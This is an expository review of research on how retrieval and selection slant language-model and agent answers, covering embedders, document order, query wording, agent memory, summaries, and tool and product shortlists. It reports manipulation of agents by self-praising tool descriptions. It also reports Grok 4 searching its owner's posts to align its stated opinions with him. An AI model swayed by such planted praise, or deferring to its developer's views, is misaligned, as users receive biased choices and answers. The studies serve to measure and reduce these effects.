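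To vary E_b, the team retrained GTE-base, an embedder with 109 million parameters. They used contrastive training, with documents about women or conservative views as the positives and documents about men or liberal views as the negatives. They made 120 embedders, 60 for each test, by varying how long they trained and how much of the network they altered. They then connected 20 from each set, covering the full range of slants, to each of six language models.

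A model's answers to the test questions can be slanted without being factually wrong. For example, when asked to name a famous athlete known for breaking records, the model can correctly name a man or a woman. In the political questions, it has to choose between a liberal and a conservative statement.

For all six models, the slant of the answers rose roughly linearly with the slant of the embedder. For each model, some level of embedder slant also brought the average slant of its answers to zero. This was true even of Llama 3.1 405B, which has about 3,700 times as many parameters as the embedder.

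On a question about what role government should play in the move to renewable energy, Llama 8B chose the liberal statement when the original embedder supplied a passage calling for government purchasing to support clean energy. It chose the conservative statement when a retrained embedder supplied a Republican text in favor of free markets. Gemma 9B still chose the liberal statement when given the Republican text.

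### Does the equation hold?

The straight-line relationship is better supported than the rest of the equation. Kim and colleagues plot their fitted lines without giving the slopes, but each slope can be estimated from two points on the line. One is the original embedder, whose political slant is −0.43, and the other is the embedder slant at which the model's answers balance.

| Model | Slant alone (L_b) | Slant with original embedder | Embedder slant that balances the answers | Estimated s | Implied ε |
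|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Llama 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.14 | −0.25 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

With an embedder slant of 0.04 and no ε, the equation predicts a slant of 0.04 − 0.81 = −0.77 for Llama 405B's answers. The measured value is 0, so ε has to be +0.77. Across models, ε is large and positive for the four that lean strongly liberal on their own and close to zero for the two that don't, so it isn't random, though Kim and colleagues describe it as a noise term.

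A weighted average fits these numbers better:

R_b = s · E_b + (1 − s) · L_b

In this version of the equation, a model's own lean matters less the more it relies on documents. With the sensitivities in the table, the error is at most 0.10 for any of the six models, while the original equation without ε is off by as much as 0.79.

This may explain why such a small embedder could offset the slant of such a large model. Llama 405B followed the documents almost completely, so little of its own slant remained. The prompt's instruction to choose the best answer "based on the CONTEXT" encouraged this. Llama 8B and Mistral followed the documents less closely, and each model's answers balanced only when the embedder had a clear conservative slant.

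However, the weighted average doesn't fit the gender test. Llama 8B had a slant of −0.52 alone, and the original embedder's documents had a slant of −0.25. With those documents, the model's slant was −0.62, which is further towards men than either number, and an average of the two must fall between them. One possible reason is that many of the retrieved passages mention both men and women, or neither. These count as zero in E_b, but the model still has to name someone and may follow its own slant.

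The same two-point estimate gives sensitivities between 0.83 and 1.12 on the gender test. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' observation that all the models were more sensitive to gender than to politics. An operator can use the straight line to predict how a particular system will respond to a change in its documents, but has to measure where the line starts, because the model's slant without documents is a poor guide to it.

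### Reverse-biased embedders

Kim and colleagues conclude that an embedder that leans the opposite way from the model usually produces more balanced answers than a neutral one. They call this reverse-biasing. In the political test, five of the six models needed an embedder with a conservative slant, although the slant was tiny for Llama 405B.

Balancing the political answers reduced retrieval quality only slightly, if at all. On a set of standard search benchmarks, the original embedder scored 0.526 for the quality of its top result, and the embedders that balanced the answers scored between 0.481 and 0.526. The team also tried a method that takes less compute, which leaves the embedder unchanged and shifts each query's vector towards the word "republican" or "female". This could balance the answers too, but it reduced the benchmark score to between 0.369 and 0.506. Picking at random from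 the top three or eight documents didn't help, because most of those documents leaned the same way.

Each model needs a different embedder to balance its answers. The embedder that balances Mistral has a slant of 0.53. If the linear trend for Llama 405B holds that far, the same embedder would give that model's answers a slant of about +0.49, as large as its original slant but in the opposite direction. An operator who replaced the language model and kept the embedder could reverse the system's slant without noticing.

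Small changes in the corpus are less of a problem. Kim and colleagues built two small collections with equal numbers of documents on each side, then varied the mix. An embedder that balanced the answers when the mix was even still did so after small shifts. With a heavily retrained embedder, the answers no longer changed linearly with the mix.

The political labels are uncertain. GPT-4o-mini labeled the documents as left, center or right, and in a check on 100 of them it agreed with human annotators 60% of the time. The humans agreed with one another 64% of the time. Even if the documents are balanced on average, each user still gets an answer based on one document, which may be one-sided.

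### Several documents at once

Most RAG systems give the model more than one document. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the equation with a separate weight for each position in the context:

R_b = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + w_kE_k + L_b + ε

E₁ is the average slant of the documents in first place, and w₁ is the model's sensitivity to that place. Suppose a model reads two documents, with w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.2, and the last two terms add up to −0.1. If the first document is always favorable (+1) and the second always unfavorable (−1), the slant of the answers is 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.2. If the documents swap places, the slant is −0.5 + 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.4.

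The equation adds up the documents' effects, which assumes that each document's influence doesn't depend on the others. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this may not strictly hold. A second document could repeat the first and add almost nothing, or rebut it and cancel its effect.

To test the equation, the researchers sorted the documents into two collections, one for each side. At each position, a reranker drew from one of the collections with a set probability. The researchers tried every combination of several slant levels, including 243 combinations for five documents, and recorded the answers of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They then fitted the weights to four-fifths of the combinations and used them to predict the answers for the rest.

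For politics, the predictions explained 90% to 99% of the variation in the slant of the answers. For gender, they explained about 99% with two documents, but less for some models with more documents, down to 40% for Gemma with five. Gemma refused about half of the gender questions in ordinary five-document retrieval, and a refusal counts as zero, which may partly explain the poor fit.

The weight of each document position differed between models. In the political test, Llama and Gemma relied most on the first documents, Mistral on the first and last, and Qwen on all of them more evenly. Adding documents reduced the influence of each position. With five documents on gender, some weights were negative, so more female documents in those positions made the answers more male. An additive equation can describe this effect but doesn't explain why it happens.

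Zhao and colleagues also used the equation to choose documents, aiming for a predicted slant within 0.1 of zero. With two or three documents, the actual slant was within that limit in 13 of 16 cases. With five documents in the gender test, it was outside the limit for three of the four models. The additive assumption seems adequate for short contexts and less reliable as the context grows.

### Retrieval can add or remove a slant

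In the same study, the effect of retrieval depended on the documents retrieved. Without documents, Llama 3.1 8B had a political slant of −0.72 and almost no gender slant (−0.07). With one retrieved document per question, its political slant shrank to −0.30, while its gender slant grew to −0.80.

The difference comes from the documents. The political collection was balanced, so it weakened the model's liberal lean. About 75% of the biographies in the gender collection were of men, as were 90% of the top results. Some of that increase may come from the occupations the questions covered.

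On the balanced political collection, the top documents had a slant of −0.12, equivalent to 112 liberal and 88 conservative documents over 200 questions. Tossing a fair coin 200 times would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten, so this is only weak evidence that GTE-base has a political lean of its own. Kim and colleagues measured −0.43 for the same embedder on a different corpus, but that figure combines the embedder's slant with the corpus's.

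Retrieval also changed whether the models took a side. Mistral refused to choose on 65.5% of the political questions when it had no documents, and on 0% when it had one document. Gemma's refusals fell from 89% to 15.5%. For these models, a slant near zero without retrieval is partly due to refusals.

Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, found that general reference material can reduce stereotyping. They gave passages from Wikipedia or a broad web crawl to Llama 3 8B and measured its preference for stereotyped completions. The overall bias score fell from 2.72 without retrieval to 2.33 with Wikipedia and 2.31 with web text. It fell for nine of ten types of bias, including race, religion and gender, and rose for socioeconomic status. When the model also reasoned step by step, the score rose to 3.41 with Wikipedia and 3.53 with web text. Reasoning without retrieval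 gave 2.77, so the increase came mainly from combining the two.

These passages came from sources that nobody had chosen for their slant, unlike the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences in Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala's experiment.

### Adding true documents to one side

Multiple-choice questions make slant easy to measure, but people usually get answers in prose, which can be hedged. In *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, Salari, Delfino and colleagues (2026) gave four models academic articles on COVID-19 treatments and compared their written answers with the articles. Answers written with the articles resembled their discourse more closely than answers written without them. But an answer based on a text will tend to share its vocabulary, so similarity is weak evidence that a model has adopted the text's position.

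Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, directly measured models' positions on 210 contested questions, five on each of 42 topics, such as whether pharmacies should sell birth control over the counter. For each topic, they added two, four, five or seven short documents that were all in favor or all against. A language model wrote them from existing arguments. Human annotators checked 252 of the 588 documents and concluded that the sources supported every verifiable claim and that every document was clearly one-sided.

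Claude Opus 4.8 answered each question from the five highest-ranked documents, and GPT-5 mini classified the answer as in favor (+1), neutral (0) or against (−1). The stance score, which is the average of these values, was +0.043 before the researchers added any documents.

| Added documents as a share of the arguments on a topic | Stance score, supporting documents added | Stance score, opposing documents added |
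|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

A score of +0.373 would result if, for example, about 55% of answers were in favor, 18% against and the rest neutral. Even at the highest share, the five documents that the model read included an average of only 1.7 added ones when the additions were supportive and 1.4 when they were opposed.

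Next, the researchers changed which five documents reached the model. A small classifier labeled the retrieved documents by stance, and the software took the highest-ranked two in favor, two against and one neutral. Separately, they tried a warning in the prompt. It told the model that one position might be overrepresented and that it should weigh the strongest evidence on each side. These are the results at the highest share:

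| What the researchers changed | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Warning only | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Quota only | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Quota and warning | +0.024 | +0.019 |

Only the five documents differed between the first and third rows. The questions, corpus, retrieval ranking, writing model, prompt and judge were the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of selection. Changing the documents removed more than half of the score in one direction and nearly all of it in the other.

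The warning alone had less effect because it didn't supply the missing arguments. It also didn't specify which side the selection favored or by how much, which a reader needs to know to discount selected evidence correctly. Warnings also worked less well than balanced results in the search experiments on people.

Yang and colleagues also compared the quota with two selection methods that ignore stance. Picking five of the top 20 documents at random left scores of +0.330 and −0.234. A standard method for reducing repetition, which favors documents unlike those already picked, left +0.197 and −0.148. When the added documents were opposed, this second method let in slightly fewer than the quota (0.90 per question, compared with 0.99), yet the answers were more slanted, so the balance between sides mattered more than the number of added documents. When the added documents were supportive, the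 difference between the two methods was too small to be conclusive.

The quota depends on the classifier's labels, which can be wrong. For a question about electronic voting machines, two documents supported the machines by attacking online voting. The classifier mislabeled both as opposing the machines, so the "balanced" set contained four documents in favor and none against. But such errors don't explain the +0.153 that remained with the quota, because the score was still +0.137 on questions for which the classifier had labeled all five documents correctly. Yang and colleagues suggest that the remainder could come from the model's own lean, the judge's standards or differences in style between the two sets of added documents.

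Four other models, from DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Moonshot, moved in the same directions. They scored between +0.318 and +0.495 with supporting documents and between −0.095 and −0.424 with opposing documents. With the quota and warning together, every score was within 0.07 of zero.

### How far the result extends

The collection was small, averaging about 35 argumentative documents per topic before the additions, so seven more made a large difference. Seven documents would be a tiny share of everything on the web about gun control. The collection is closer in size to a company's internal files, or to the little that has been published on a new topic.

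The prompt also required the models to use only the retrieved documents, answer directly, and not say that the documents were insufficient, which made them depend heavily on what they received. A chatbot that can use its own knowledge or search again may be less sensitive to which documents it receives.

GPT-5 mini's classifications matched reference labels on 45 of 50 answers, but a model had drafted those labels before one of the researchers reviewed them. All 50 answers came from the collection without added documents, so the check provides little evidence of GPT-5 mini's accuracy on the more slanted answers.

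A score of zero is also a debatable target. It could mean that every answer is neutral, or that half are strongly in favor and half strongly against. The evidence on a question also isn't always evenly divided. In the earlier 20-document example, a quota of two documents on each side would leave a naive reader undecided about a claim that is probably false. The experiment shows that selection changes the answers, but not what the right balance would be.

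### False documents

Most research on tampering with RAG systems concerns false documents that an attacker plants in a corpus so that a model will repeat their claims. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence in the Health Domain*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) gave models helpful, harmful and deliberately misleading documents about health questions. The misleading documents made the answers agree with the medical evidence much less often, but models could remain accurate when they also had helpful documents.

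The rest of the context therefore matters for false documents as well as one-sided ones. The defenses differ, though, because a fact-checker could catch a false claim about a medicine but would find nothing wrong with the documents that Yang and colleagues added.

### What makes a document persuasive to a model

A passage's relevance strongly influences a model's answer. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, studied passages that look relevant to a factual question but don't contain the answer. They told a model to answer from one such passage or to decline if the answer wasn't there. They considered a passage more distracting when the model was less likely to decline.

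A single highly distracting passage lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B by about six percentage points, even though the correct passage was also in the context. Vector-based retrievers returned at least one such distracting passage in their top ten results for more than 60% of questions. These passages were mostly near the top of the ranking, and lower-ranked passages had little effect. Better retrievers found more correct passages but also more distracting ones.

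Some of the features that make a retriever rank a passage highly also seem to make a model use it. On a contested question, a retriever could therefore rank a relevant but weak argument highly, and the model could then use it. This is an inference, because the experiment used only factual questions.

The effect of credibility is harder to assess because many experiments leave out the information a reader would use to judge it. Yang and colleagues gave the models the body of each document without its title, and Kim and colleagues inserted only the retrieved text. In both experiments, a model could favor a medical journal over an anonymous blog only if the text itself revealed the source. The results show how models respond to unattributed arguments, which might have a different effect in a system that displays the publisher.

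In their warning, Yang and colleagues also told the model not to let one long or forceful document determine the answer. The documents added in their experiment were all between 45 and 82 words, so length was hardly an issue. The warning might help more with ordinary web pages, which vary much more in length.

### Conflict with what the model already knows

A model's political lean without documents doesn't reveal how easily selected documents will move it. Kim and colleagues found no tendency for models with strong views to resist documents that oppose them. Mistral leaned strongly liberal and had an estimated sensitivity of about 0.5, while Gemma 27B had no measured lean and a sensitivity of only 0.1. Qwen 2 7B also leaned strongly liberal, but its sensitivity was low, and no embedder in the experiment could balance its answers.

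These tests involve disputes in which both answers are acceptable. Models may resist a document more when it contradicts a fact they learned in training. Amirshahi and colleagues found that models resisted misinformation about COVID-19 better than other health misinformation. The researchers suggest that this is because later training often targets well-known falsehoods. If so, selection may have the most influence on obscure subjects, as it did in the experiments on people.

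### Does the order of documents matter?

Earlier research found that models make better use of information at the beginning or end of their context than in the middle. Cuconasu and colleagues confirmed this under controlled conditions by moving one relevant passage through a list of five, where the other passages were mostly harmless. Qwen 2.5 7B answered correctly 82.7% of the time when the relevant passage came last and 79.0% when it came second. Distracting passages also had more influence at the beginning and end.

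The effect of passage position mostly disappeared when the researchers used passages that a retriever actually returned. They tried five ways of ordering the top five passages, including two based on the positions each model had favored in the controlled tests. None was significantly better than a random order for any of the four models. Their explanation is that relevant and distracting passages both rank near the top, so an order that puts the relevant ones in favored positions tends to put the distracting ones there too.

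Zhao and colleagues found that some document positions influenced answers more than others, but they controlled which side filled each position. Cuconasu and colleagues measured average accuracy, which does not change when an order helps on some questions and hurts equally on others. On contested questions, the effects might not cancel. If documents on one side regularly rank first, and the model relies most on the first document, its answers will regularly lean toward that side.

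The evidence that a model's answers depend on which documents it receives is much stronger than the evidence that they depend on the documents' order, because neither team varied the order of an ordinary retriever's results on contested questions. The experiments on people also gave stronger evidence for an effect of selection than for an effect of order. A model receives all the selected documents at once, whatever their order, but none of those that the selection stage left out.

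## Selection inside agents: queries, memory and tools

A RAG system that answers a single question usually selects text once. An agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, works from selected text at every step. It writes its own search queries, recalls notes from earlier tasks and picks from a shortlist of tools. On long tasks, it may also rely on summaries of its earlier actions. What it reads at one step influences what it looks for next.

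Small tilts of the kind described earlier can therefore build up. If several steps each favor one side, independently of one another, their tilts multiply:

odds in the final context = tilt₁ × tilt₂ × … × tiltₙ × odds in the collection

If 40% of the documents in a collection favor a claim, and the query, the ranking and a summary each tilt the selection toward it by multiplying the odds by 1.5, the odds rise from 0.67 to 2.25. That means 69% of the text the agent receives favors the claim. Tilts in opposite directions would offset each other.

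### One task, step by step

For *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) built small fictional worlds in which they could follow an agent's searches. One task asks which organization the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. The route to the answer starts with a document about a delegation, which leads to the curator, Dagny Hollman, and then to Cobalt Laboratories. Another chain of documents leads from the organizing committee to Ilsa Kalvane and then to a company called Meridian Analytics, without reaching the answer.

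The first query in the agent's history is "the Norwick Trials organizing committee". The search tool returns three documents, ranking the one about the committee first and the useful one, about the delegation, second. The next query is "Ilsa Kalvane biography", so the first result has already set the direction of the search. Eight more searches follow. If the agent continues this way, it will arrive at Meridian Analytics, and an agent instructed to email the curator's organization would email the wrong one.

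The researchers wrote these ten steps themselves, inserted them into the agent's history and let the agent continue. They counted a switch if at least one later search returned mostly documents from the productive route. Qwen3-Next switched every time when it had no history and 87% of the time after ten irrelevant steps, but only 23.5% of the time after ten dead-end steps. Compared with irrelevant steps, dead-end steps reduced switching by 4 to 17 percentage points in seven of the other eight models and had no effect on the eighth, MiniMax M2.5.

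Agents that reach a dead end through their own searches may behave differently. In an exploratory version, the researchers rigged the early results and let the agents search for themselves. Many agents finished before reaching an ordinary results page, but those that reached one generally switched.

### Query wording as a filter

The wording of a query affects which texts an agent retrieves. In the earlier example about school hours, the report on bus costs narrowly missed being selected. Suppose an agent searches instead for "problems with later school start times", which has the vector (0.4, 0.8). The bus report now scores 0.80, the attendance report 0.76 and the sleep study 0.68. The agent therefore reads the bus report instead of the sleep study, even though the embedder and corpus are the same.

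People write one-sided queries without meaning to. Leung and Urminsky (2025) ran 21 studies with 9,906 participants for *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics and wrote a search term for each. Between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned to one side, depending on the topic. The lean correlated weakly with people's existing beliefs (0.13 to 0.24).

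Other studies randomly assigned people search terms, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, people's beliefs after searching differed in the direction of their assigned term, with differences ranging from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. The difference disappeared when people with different terms saw identical results, so it came from the results rather than the wording of the terms. The search terms also affected behavior. Among 346 students, 52% of those who had searched for the health benefits of caffeine took home a caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

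Xiao and Yu ran a similar test on models, but about facts instead of opinions. An agent had to name, for example, the author of a fictional book of tables. The collection held equal numbers of documents supporting the right and wrong answers. In one version, the user added a wrong guess and asked the agent to check it. The table shows how many percentage points this guess took off three measures.

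| Model | Correct answers | Searches that turned up opposing evidence | Trials in which the agent opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 lost no accuracy. The two GPT models failed mostly at the search, often not retrieving the evidence against the guess. Qwen3-Next usually retrieved it but often didn't open it. The last three models nearly always found the evidence, and their errors came mainly from how they used it.

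For the GPT models, this looks like the narrow search effect, but the search tool could be a simpler explanation. It matched keywords, so a query that repeated the name in the user's guess would return documents containing that name, whatever the agent was trying to find. The models may also have deferred to the user. The effects were smaller and less consistent when agents formed their own hypothesis before searching, which is closer to what people do.

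### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's posts

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a contested question. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt by asking for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched the web for Musk's stance, then searched X for his posts mentioning Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

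The search engine returned results that matched the query, so the slant came from the query. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed the question from whom "you" support to whom "one" should support, Grok ran five searches and, despite the one-word limit, produced a table of arguments from both sides.

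Grok's operating instructions told the model to look for sources representing all parties on controversial questions and did not mention Musk's views. Willison guessed that the behavior was unintended and arose because the model could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI similarly reported that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so it could align itself with the company.

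xAI added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also fixed a related problem, which Willison (2025) described in a separate post. When users asked for Grok's surname, it searched the web and found a meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". A new instruction told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

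The Grok case shows that a model's idea of its own role can narrow a search, even when it is instructed to seek variety. *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (The Decoder, 2025) mentions similar searches on abortion and immigration. How often this happened is unclear, because the evidence consists of individual examples and the same question could lead to different searches. The effect of Musk's posts on Grok's conclusions is also uncertain, because nobody compared a large set of its answers with and without them.

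### Which results an agent opens

After a search, an agent usually sees a list of titles and short extracts and chooses which documents to open. The order of results therefore has more influence than when a model receives every document in full.

Xiao and Yu gave agents a results page with one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one irrelevant document. The agents could search or open documents only three times in total. Putting the wrong document first increased wrong answers by 8 to 66 percentage points in nine of the ten models. For the tenth, Claude Fable 5, too many responses were missing to tell. When the researchers supplied all the evidence in full, the order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models.

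In the experiments on people, the order of results seemed to matter mainly because it affected which ones they read. Claude Opus 5's results also fit that explanation. It gave the wrong answer in 43% of the trials where it didn't open the document with the right answer, and in none of the 58 where it did. But GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 of 200 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them, so unopened documents can't be the whole explanation.

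The task was also hard to answer correctly. In one example world, three documents supported the right answer and two supported the wrong one, but the first page showed one of each. An agent that read only those two would see a tie and could reasonably decline to choose. GLM-5 declined in 89% of trials.

### What accumulates in context

During a task, an agent's context fills with search results, documents and conversation, and many systems also add text from earlier sessions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this accumulated text changes the positions a model takes. They asked a model a question, had it debate, read or do research, and then asked the question again. They also gave it tasks in which its choice of tool or action implied a position. For example, a model that had opposed a ban on single-use plastics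 might have to choose between plastic and reusable utensils.

In the debates, two models from different developers argued over moral dilemmas and requests that raise safety concerns. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and its actions in 40.6%. These results are weak evidence about neutral reading, because the other model was trying to persuade GPT-5. Some of the changes were also about whether to answer a risky request rather than beliefs about the world.

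The reading experiment is closer to retrieval. The models read up to 80,000 words by or about conservative or progressive figures, then answered 51 political survey questions. In a separate condition, they researched the same figures and works on the web. The table shows the percentage of positions and choices that changed.

| Model | Stated positions, after assigned reading | Stated positions, after own research | Tool choices, after assigned reading | Tool choices, after own research |
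|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 10.8 | 23.3 | 24.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 9.5 | 25.6 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 15.6 | 10.8 |

The models' stated positions tended to move towards the side taken by the text they read. The researchers assigned the texts, so the result shows how susceptible the models are to one-sided reading, but not whether a retriever would give them one-sided texts. When the models did their own research, their stated positions changed less in every case. Geng and colleagues suggest this is because research agents save short extracts and summaries instead of whole books.

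Tool choices changed about as often after research as after reading. Changes in either direction count, so some may be ordinary inconsistency between runs. GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated positions after research but 9.9% of its tool choices, which could mean that its tool choices are less stable to begin with.

A relevance filter might not prevent these shifts. On a smaller set of ten political topics, Grok 4 changed position 90% of the time after reading three conservative texts. It still did so 83% of the time when the researchers blanked out the 50 sentences most closely related to each topic, and 90% of the time when they supplied only those sentences. Either the relevant sentences or the remaining text alone was therefore usually enough to change the model's position.

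### Agents that imitate their past

Many agents keep a record of earlier tasks and retrieve the most similar ones as examples. The retriever therefore determines which earlier tasks an agent follows. *Operative Contexts* (2026) distinguishes an agent's stored memory from its "operative context", the information that guides its behavior. An agent can have the right note in storage but act on an outdated one without the user noticing.

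*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin et al., 2025) studied three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to query health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified network attacks. The more closely a new task resembled the past task retrieved from memory, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output. This helps when the old output was correct, but it also spreads errors. If the agent copies an error and stores the result, a later search can retrieve either the original or the copy.

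All three agents started with a small set of examples. The researchers then varied which new episodes they could store:

| New episodes stored | Health records (% correct) | Driving (% successful) | Network attacks (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those that matched the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

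Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, although the difference was tiny for network attacks. The best results required knowing the correct answers, which a working agent usually doesn't have. These tasks measure accuracy, not slant, but imitation could work the same way on contested questions. For example, an agent that once researched a policy using sources from one side might retrieve that episode and repeat the same searches.

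### Working from summaries

A long task can produce more text than fits in a model's context, so software often replaces the older part with a summary. Writing a summary is another selection step, and later steps can't recover what the summary left out unless the original is still available. Agents may also store general rules drawn from past tasks.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared agents that kept such rules and summaries with agents that kept only the raw record of what happened. Their own method generates new guidance from the raw record for each task, then discards it. In all four settings, discarding the guidance worked better than storing it for later tasks, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points. The largest difference was on simulated household tasks, where the Llama 4 Scout model succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded the guidance and 26.7%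 when it kept it.

A mistaken rule can also return after it is deleted. The record of actions the agent took under the rule stays in memory, and the agent may derive the same rule again when it looks there for lessons. Wang and colleagues call this "error reproduction". They found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this explanation, but these don't prove that one caused the other.

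These experiments concern lessons carried from one task to the next. A summary written partway through a single task might do less damage because it covers the same task, or more damage because the agent depends on it entirely.

### Choosing tools

An agent may have access to thousands of tools, such as weather services or email senders. According to *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025), software usually retrieves a shortlist of the tools that best match the request and puts their names and descriptions in the model's context. The model then picks one from the shortlist, so it cannot choose a tool that was left out, however good that tool is.

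To see how models choose from a shortlist, the researchers assembled ten groups of five tools that could do the same job. Their measure of bias compares how often a model picks each tool with an even split:

bias = ½ × (|P₁ − 1/K| + |P₂ − 1/K| + … + |P_K − 1/K|)

K is the number of tools, and P₁ is the share of requests for which the model picks the first tool. If a model picks one of five tools 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, the bias is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4, so 40% of its choices would have to change to make the split even. A model's overall score is the average of this bias and the same measure for positions in the list. The seven models scored between 0.25 and 0.38. When no tool stood out, models relied more on position in the list.

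The order in which tools are listed can have a very large effect on which one a model uses. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 two identical tools. It correctly used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. When they added a sentence to one description claiming that the tool was the most effective and should be used whenever possible, GPT-4.1 used it more than seven times as often as the same tool without the sentence.

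Such a bias is unfair to one provider but doesn't harm the user if the two tools are equally good. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested unequal tools. In preregistered experiments on two small OpenAI models, adding several kinds of praise to a tool's description raised its share of choices by about 43 percentage points. GPT-5.4-nano chose a tool whose numerical limit was too low for the task 16% of the time without praise and 51% of the time with it. In one such task, the file was 300 megabytes and the praised tool accepted only 5 megabytes. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, with or without praise.

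With identical tools, the first one listed had a share of selections 72 percentage points higher than the second's, but order made no difference when a tool's coverage ruled it out. Which position is preferred also depends on the model. In an earlier exploratory study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time.

All three experiments gave the model its shortlist of tools directly, so they don't measure the effect of the retriever that would normally make it. The retriever and the model may favor the same tools, though. Blankenstein and colleagues found that the best predictor of a model's choice was how closely a tool's description matched the request, which is also what tool retrievers typically select for.

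### Choosing products

Shopping agents also choose from lists that someone else has ranked. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) gave three models pages showing eight products in two rows, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges. All three models preferred the top row, but they preferred different columns. The researchers estimated that Claude Sonnet 4 would buy a product about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom-right corner.

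For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top raised its chance of selection about as much as halving its price. For a product with a 10% chance of selection, an "Overall Pick" badge raised that chance to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8% or 9%.

A model update can abruptly change these preferences. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top. A marketplace that had arranged its page for the preview version would then have been promoting the wrong products.

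The models still preferred certain positions when they received a plain text list instead of a web page, and telling them to ignore position barely reduced this preference. However, each agent chose from a single page, while a real shopping agent could open the product pages, read reviews and compare other stores.

### Do agents correct for what they were shown?

Unlike a system that retrieves only once, an agent can search again, look for opposing evidence and compare sources. Many agents recover from a bad start. In the tasks with a dead end, eight of the nine models still found the productive route more than 80% of the time. Three of the Claude models were unaffected by a user's wrong guess.

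Telling an agent to look for evidence against its leading hypothesis often improves its accuracy, but not always. In exploratory tests by Xiao and Yu, this instruction raised Qwen3-Next's accuracy by 23 percentage points, and the model opened opposing evidence more often. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30 points even though it opened hardly any more of that evidence. MiniMax M2.5 opened more of it, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. Telling Qwen3-Next to read at least one source for each candidate answer made little difference to its accuracy.

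Searching again may not help if the new query resembles the old one. In a study of only 130 people, Leung and Urminsky found that people who searched twice ended up with beliefs as closely tied to their initial beliefs as people who searched once. Asking people beforehand to imagine the results of the opposite search term roughly halved the gap between the two groups. Showing people broader results also changed their beliefs, and they found those results just as useful and relevant.

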